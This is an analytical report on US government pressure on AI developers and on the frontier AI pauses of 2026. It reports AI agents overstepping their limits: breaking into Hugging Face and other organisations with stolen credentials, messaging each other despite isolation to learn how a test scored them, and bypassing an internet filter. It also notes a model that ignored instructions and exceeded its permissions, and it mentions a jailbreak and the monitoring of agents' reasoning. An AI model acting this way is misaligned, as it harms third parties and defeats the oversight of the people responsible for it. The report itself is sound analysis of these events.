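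These rulings conflict less than they seem to. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer, since all of them train models to refuse some requests. Anthropic raised a similar objection when it asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October.

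The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

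### What the threats achieved

Despite the threats, Anthropic kept both limits through the loss of its Pentagon business, months of litigation and a defeat in the D.C. Circuit. The threats did change which companies supplied the military with AI.

Hours after Trump's announcement on 27 February, OpenAI said it had agreed to provide models for the department's classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, which sounded much like Anthropic's limits. The published clauses were weaker. They allowed use for all lawful purposes and barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all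 lawful uses" standard earlier that week.

The department could therefore find other suppliers on terms closer to its own, as American police could after the large companies restricted facial recognition. But replacing Claude took time, and a month after the ban the department was still using it in the bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

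The government may have had more influence on the companies it did not punish. Any developer negotiating with the Pentagon after February 2026 knew it could be punished for refusing. OpenAI might have accepted the same terms without that risk, since it wanted the business and Altman presented the agreement as consistent with its principles. No internal document that would settle this has become public.

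### Screening models before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on testing advanced models. It gave federal agencies duties and deadlines but required nothing of developers.

Agencies had 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under the framework, a company could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The company and the government would jointly choose which partners got early access, so that operators of power grids or hospitals, for example, could fix their software first. The order says that nothing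 in this section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The companies probably influenced the length of the review. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that Trump had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May when the White House abruptly postponed it. That draft gave the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI praised the final version.

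Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but says it creates a substantial government system for testing models. A later president or Congress could make the same tests compulsory without having to create them. A developer that wants federal contracts may also hesitate to refuse a voluntary request.

It is hard to tell whether the order has changed what developers do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House on 4 August to discuss the framework, which the government kept private. Smaller developers objected, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). In September a group of organisations asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation,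 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Some of the testing would have happened without the order. Anthropic says that it worked with the US government for weeks before launching Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, to look for ways around the model's safeguards. Most of that work must have come before Trump signed the order. The framework may have made such tests more regular and extended them to other companies, but outsiders cannot check this without a published list of tests and dates.

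### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5

Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer. It also withdrew Mythos 5, a more powerful related model.

Anthropic shut down access to Mythos because of a US government order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an export control directive on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic said it disagreed with the directive but would obey, so it would almost certainly have kept access open otherwise.

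The directive did not cover American users. They lost access because Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). A rule about who may use a model can therefore lead a company to withdraw it from everyone if the company cannot tell which users the rule covers.

The government's reason is less certain. The letter gave no details, and Anthropic had received only spoken evidence when it published its statement. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. By Anthropic's account, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. It had exposed a few minor known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

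If Anthropic was right, the suspension did little to improve security, because anyone who wanted to find those flaws could use a rival's model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had classified information about what malicious users could do with the method.

On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had relaxed the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 with separate government approval. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. He could have meant a technical fix, a promise about future conduct or just a better explanation of the safeguards.

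The suspension therefore left no lasting gap in access, but it may have a longer effect on how companies prepare. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to determine users' nationality. A company that can do so could obey a similar directive without cutting off everyone, which might also make officials more willing to issue one.

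The White House said that its June screening order created no compulsory licence, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to take a model off the market. If officials can do that to a model they dislike, developers have a strong reason to cooperate with voluntary tests.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump presented a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations. Six executives signed the accord: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

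Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates for the Accord's four steps, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists.

| Step | What the companies promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
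| Internal team | Check that the controls work and get faults fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it breaks no law and faces no fine. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator and a standard that suit it. The auditors report to the company's own board committee, and none of the four steps requires a company to publish the results. The 2023 commitments had some of the same weakness, although the Accord at least has outside auditors to check on companies.

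Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the Accord as a shift towards "self-policing" after the June order, which had at least provided for government tests. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) similarly interprets it as permission to press ahead. On 4 October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

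By early December, the publicly reported result was a set of deadlines, the first still weeks away. If all the signatories hire auditors by the end of the year, leading developers will have outside checks at least a year before Illinois requires them in 2028. That would be a real change in the terms on which they release models. The Accord might deserve only part of the credit, since the summer's break-ins had given the companies their own reasons to tighten controls, and at least Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Illinois audits were coming.

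### Speed, favouritism and review

The best argument for this kind of pressure is its speed. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 withdrawn on the day it sent its letter, whereas Congress has debated frontier AI for years without passing the FRONTIER Act. If a model were about to help someone attack a power grid, a government that could act only through new legislation would be too slow to stop it. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. While protesting against the directive, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

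Informal pressure is also easy to adjust. Officials cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30 in under two weeks, and lifted the controls on Fable 5 once they were satisfied. A mistake in a statute, however, can take years to correct. The EU, for example, had to amend the AI Act to postpone its high-risk rules.

The same freedom lets officials favour companies they like and punish those they don't. Lin's ruling is unusually strong evidence that this happened, because she relied on the government's own records. Favouritism can also be less deliberate. Large developers were present when officials discussed the screening framework, while smaller ones complained that they could not see the rules. Anthropic's experience helps explain why its draft bill would make officials go through a judge to order a model halted.

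Courts can review these actions, but the process is slow. Anthropic needed six months to get a final ruling against one designation, and the other is still in force. The Fable 5 directive ended in less than three weeks, so no judge decided whether it was justified. Because no reasons for the directive were published, other developers can't learn from it what would make their own models acceptable.

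The executive can also quickly lose what it gains this way. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later proposed using against Anthropic, to order developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

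## Calls to slow frontier AI and the pauses of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, seven months before Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests. The signatories wanted every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

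Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI for about twenty years, chose not to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME column on 29 March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he predicted that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would enforce it by tracking AI chips and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres that broke the ban.

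### What the 2023 letter changed

No leading laboratory paused. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a model meant to compete with GPT-4, and Musk started a new AI company, xAI, within months of signing. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI was probably following its own schedule, since Altman also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail and the company had left a long gap between models before.

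Supporters of the letter and the column claim, more modestly, that the two pieces changed what politicians talked about. Some direct evidence supports this. On 30 March a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's prediction. In April, 12 members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act replied publicly to the letter. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked for an international summit. Britain hosted one in November.

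However, ChatGPT was already one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history and GPT-4 had just come out, so politicians would very probably have taken up AI in 2023 even without the letter. The debate had mostly been about bias, privacy and jobs, and the campaigners probably brought the loss of control over AI into it some months earlier than would otherwise have happened.

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. No leading developer announced a change of plan this time either.

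### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had already promised to stop under some conditions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search would. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. Anthropic would hold a model back if it did not have the right safeguards for the model's level.

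The policy had at least one small effect. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that safety staff warned Dario Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He still ordered further tests. They took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, so Anthropic released it. No regulator or newspaper seems to have been involved.

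Anthropic then loosened the policy. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4, including the tests that would warn of it, before reaching level 3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released its first level 3 model in May 2025 without the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a 2024 revision.

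In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone.

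Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a model. The new policy probably did not require the delay because, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In June 2026, before the worst incident of the year, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause frontier AI together, Quartz reported. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* covered doubts about how close this was. The same month, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello, in *Policy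 on the AI Exponential*.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them.

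Altman at first remained optimistic after the breach. On a podcast dated 25 July, he said that humanity was now in the singularity, the point at which AI progress moves beyond human control or understanding, and that he expected it to be "hugely positive" (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*).

### What the companies stopped

The pauses that followed affected different stages of training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers score a model's answers. The November delay affected pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

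| Announced or reported in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or postponed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Hacking tests run by outside firms, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
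| 15 September | Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | From November to January, at least six weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

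OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public on 3 September, only six days after it restarted its largest run following the August pauses.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a more capable system that behaved like the Hugging Face agents could do far more damage. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

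OpenAI's next pause came within two weeks. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the trigger to 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI referred to this pause in the past tense but did not say when it ended.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra often ignored instructions, which made it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. The company therefore had a commercial reason to shelve it too. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that OpenAI instead launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price, so customers still got a new release that week.

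### The two statements of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a delay to pretraining, which drew more attention than its other announcements. Some reports confused this with a delayed release. Denar, a Macedonian news site relaying Bloomberg, first says that Anthropic had postponed publishing a new model and only later mentions the earlier stage of development. Anthropic also paused releases, but that was a separate decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes both. Neither the delay nor the pause took existing Claude models away from customers.

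Anthropic said it would use the six weeks to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its own systems. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "will extend the delay" if it is not satisfied by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

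Amodei also announced a rule meant to slow recursive self-improvement. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using that model for research on future models, except for safety work. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so people have time to study each model before it helps build the next one.

Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They announced no new delay. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that nobody pass a given capability threshold without showing that adequate safeguards are in place. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. This position is closer to the 2025 statement than anything OpenAI's leaders had said in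 response to it, though the people who signed that statement wanted a ban first and wanted the public to have a say in lifting it.

OpenAI proposes to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. The idea came from an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists the objections. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on private code, so outsiders cannot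 check them. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

### Why the companies paused

The incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. The July breach showed that OpenAI could not reliably contain its own agents, and a company that keeps training such agents risks another break-in and possible lawsuits. The September pause came within days of a new failure. OpenAI would probably not have stopped training in either month without these incidents.

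Incidents explain Anthropic's conduct less completely. Its August pause followed its discovery, announced on 30 July, that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. But Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one caused the November delay. The Hugging Face breach was still one of his two stated reasons for wanting a slower pace, so it probably contributed to the delay. In June, Anthropic had already called for a way to slow down, so the breach cannot have given the company the idea.

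Google's behaviour suggests that an incident was not enough by itself to make a developer pause. Its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May, in one case by guessing passwords, but Google does not seem to have announced a comparable pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article very hostile to Anthropic, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Google's incident was much smaller than OpenAI's, and Google may have taken precautions that it did not publicise. Still, developers' own decisions could explain much of the difference.

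Journalists probably had more effect on disclosure than on the pauses. Google revealed the Gemini break-ins in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Hugging Face made its own intrusion public, and OpenAI would have had to repair its test environment even without press coverage. Coverage also made each further incident more embarrassing, and there had been several by September.

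Political pressure is harder to rule out for the September pause. The week OpenAI paused training, Australia's prime minister said he had complained to Altman that the company took far too long to report that one of its agents had got into a government health statistics site. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the pause to similar intrusions on American government sites. OpenAI linked it to the agent that had got past the filter. Both explanations could be true, but a company in trouble with governments has reason to prefer the technical one.

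The timing of the official inquiries matches the pauses less well. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in early September, after OpenAI's August pauses had ended. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies became public only on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026), so it could have made the companies' lawyers more careful all summer. There is no public sign that the FTC asked anyone to stop training.

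The prospect of a new law may have mattered more in November. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, which Bloomberg's report in Denar says made a safety law more likely, and legislators were already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. A company that expects a compulsory waiting period loses little by starting a shorter one early, and it can then tell Congress that the idea works. The 14-day rule could therefore have been an early response to an expected law. This explains the pretraining delay less well, because the bill published in July would not have required one, and a law passed in 2027 would not have applied to a model whose training started in November 2026.

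Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest such sale on record. If Amodei had wanted the delay to impress buyers of those shares, he would have done better to announce it before the sale. His September essay, however, came before the sale, when Anthropic had already filed draft papers. On 30 November the shares rose 15.9 per cent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The rise may have had causes other than the delay, as the shares had fallen the week before and Reuters reported that day that Anthropic was about to publish research on encryption.

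The delay could also have a technical cause. Large training runs often start late for technical reasons, and a company has an interest in describing such a delay as caution. Anthropic is the only source for the November start date. But the company has moved more than a hundred people to other work, which is a large change to make only to excuse a late start.

No single cause explains all the pauses. OpenAI probably would not have paused without the incidents. The managers' own views seem to have mattered most in Anthropic's November delay, and the incidents and the election made those views easier to act on.

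### Employees and their limits

Staff put pressure on both companies. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Several employees then posted their own estimates of the danger. Mikita Balesni of OpenAI put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10 per cent. Employees also called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its title is nearly the same as that of Amodei's September essay, but that alone does not establish who influenced whom.

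Amodei's account of hiring is better evidence. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This supports Wiblin's argument that AI companies fear losing talent to a more responsible rival. Zvi Mowshowitz reasonably cautions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that people who want a job at Anthropic know what it likes to hear, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about safety.

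Researchers' objections also seem to have influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. They had test results showing that the model exceeded its permissions, and the company could not easily sell it in that state.

OpenAI's dismissal of three other researchers suggests how far such influence goes. The company announced the dismissals on 1 October, saying the three had mishandled sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal named them as Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

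The researchers and OpenAI disagree about the reason for the dismissals. Korbak wrote that managers told him verbally, without giving details, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI said on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say what the researchers had disclosed.

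Outsiders cannot settle this. In OpenAI's favour, it had tolerated public criticism for weeks. Korbak had posted in September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But even if OpenAI's account is true, other employees now know that close contact with an outside evaluator can end in dismissal without a written reason. They may be more careful about what they tell METR, and outside evaluation depends on such conversations.

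OpenAI's staff were able to overrule its board in November 2023 because nearly all of them acted together. After the board dismissed Altman, 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding his return, and the board gave way within days. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and their cause also protected the value of their shares. The few safety specialists who left later did not have the same power. By May 2024, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, eight people known for their concerns about safety had recently left, some of them dismissed. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team, said it had struggled to get computing power despite a promise of 20 per cent of the company's total. These departures did not stop OpenAI's work on larger models.

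In an open letter on 8 October, the dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the first threshold should depend on that ability. The researchers may have persuaded their managers before losing their jobs, or the managers may have agreed with them all along.

### How much progress six weeks is worth

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, it rises by 1.6 to 1.7 points in six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay. That is about a tenth of the 17-point rise between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the six months that the 2023 letter asked for, the score would rise by 7 to 7.5 points.

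This is only a rough guide, and the effect on the frontier could easily be zero, because Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company. If Google or OpenAI releases the next leading model on schedule, the best score will rise as if Anthropic had not waited. The delay would then change which company leads, and perhaps which model customers use.

A training run that starts six weeks late may not delay the release by exactly six weeks. The delay could be shorter if Anthropic shortens later stages or uses its chips in the meantime for experiments that make the run more efficient. It could also be longer, because the staff Anthropic moved to security and alignment are not improving the next model's abilities, and because the pause on general releases has no end date.

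The effect may also grow with time. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Anthropic would therefore lose roughly as much progress from a six-week delay now as from a twelve-week delay in 2025. If each model speeds up work on the next, delaying one also delays its successors.

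Amodei's own standard is higher than any of these figures. He wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is 6 to 12 per cent of that. How much the extra time improves safety depends on what Anthropic does with it, which index points do not measure.

### The charge of self-interest

Many critics think the companies want favourable rules or publicity more than safety. In October 2025 David Sacks, then still at the White House, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of "regulatory capture", meaning that the company was frightening the public to get laws that suited it. The political scientist Dave Karpf raised a related objection to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell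 shares, and he does not think the industry should police itself. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the same tension in companies that call for a slower pace while raising money to build more.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a start-up that makes AI video tools, objected that only companies with large legal teams could cope with the rules proposed in November, and that Amodei had not explained who would control the officials with power to stop a model. Amodei also endorsed three bills to tighten export controls, one of which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. That would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times had already dismissed the September essay as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

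*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) gave the usual reply to Sacks, that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. This is one journalist's impression, based on long experience of corporate spin, but some of their conduct supports it. Amodei delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, when a delay was costly and nobody outside the company was asking for one. In November he opposed letting companies escape lawsuits by complying with a safety law, and wrote that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. A company that only wanted easy rules would have asked for the opposite, though Anthropic's leaked draft bill had come closer to doing so six weeks earlier.

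A company can also make the same request out of sincere concern or self-interest. If it slows down alone, it may lose customers to companies that don't, so it has a commercial reason to want a law that slows everyone. OpenAI gave this reason, citing the "real competitive cost" of its September pause. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman admitting that limits were "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

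Readers can judge the pauses without knowing what Amodei or Altman privately believes if someone independent can check what the companies do. The evaluators promised in September were supposed to make this possible. By early December, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in but had not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.
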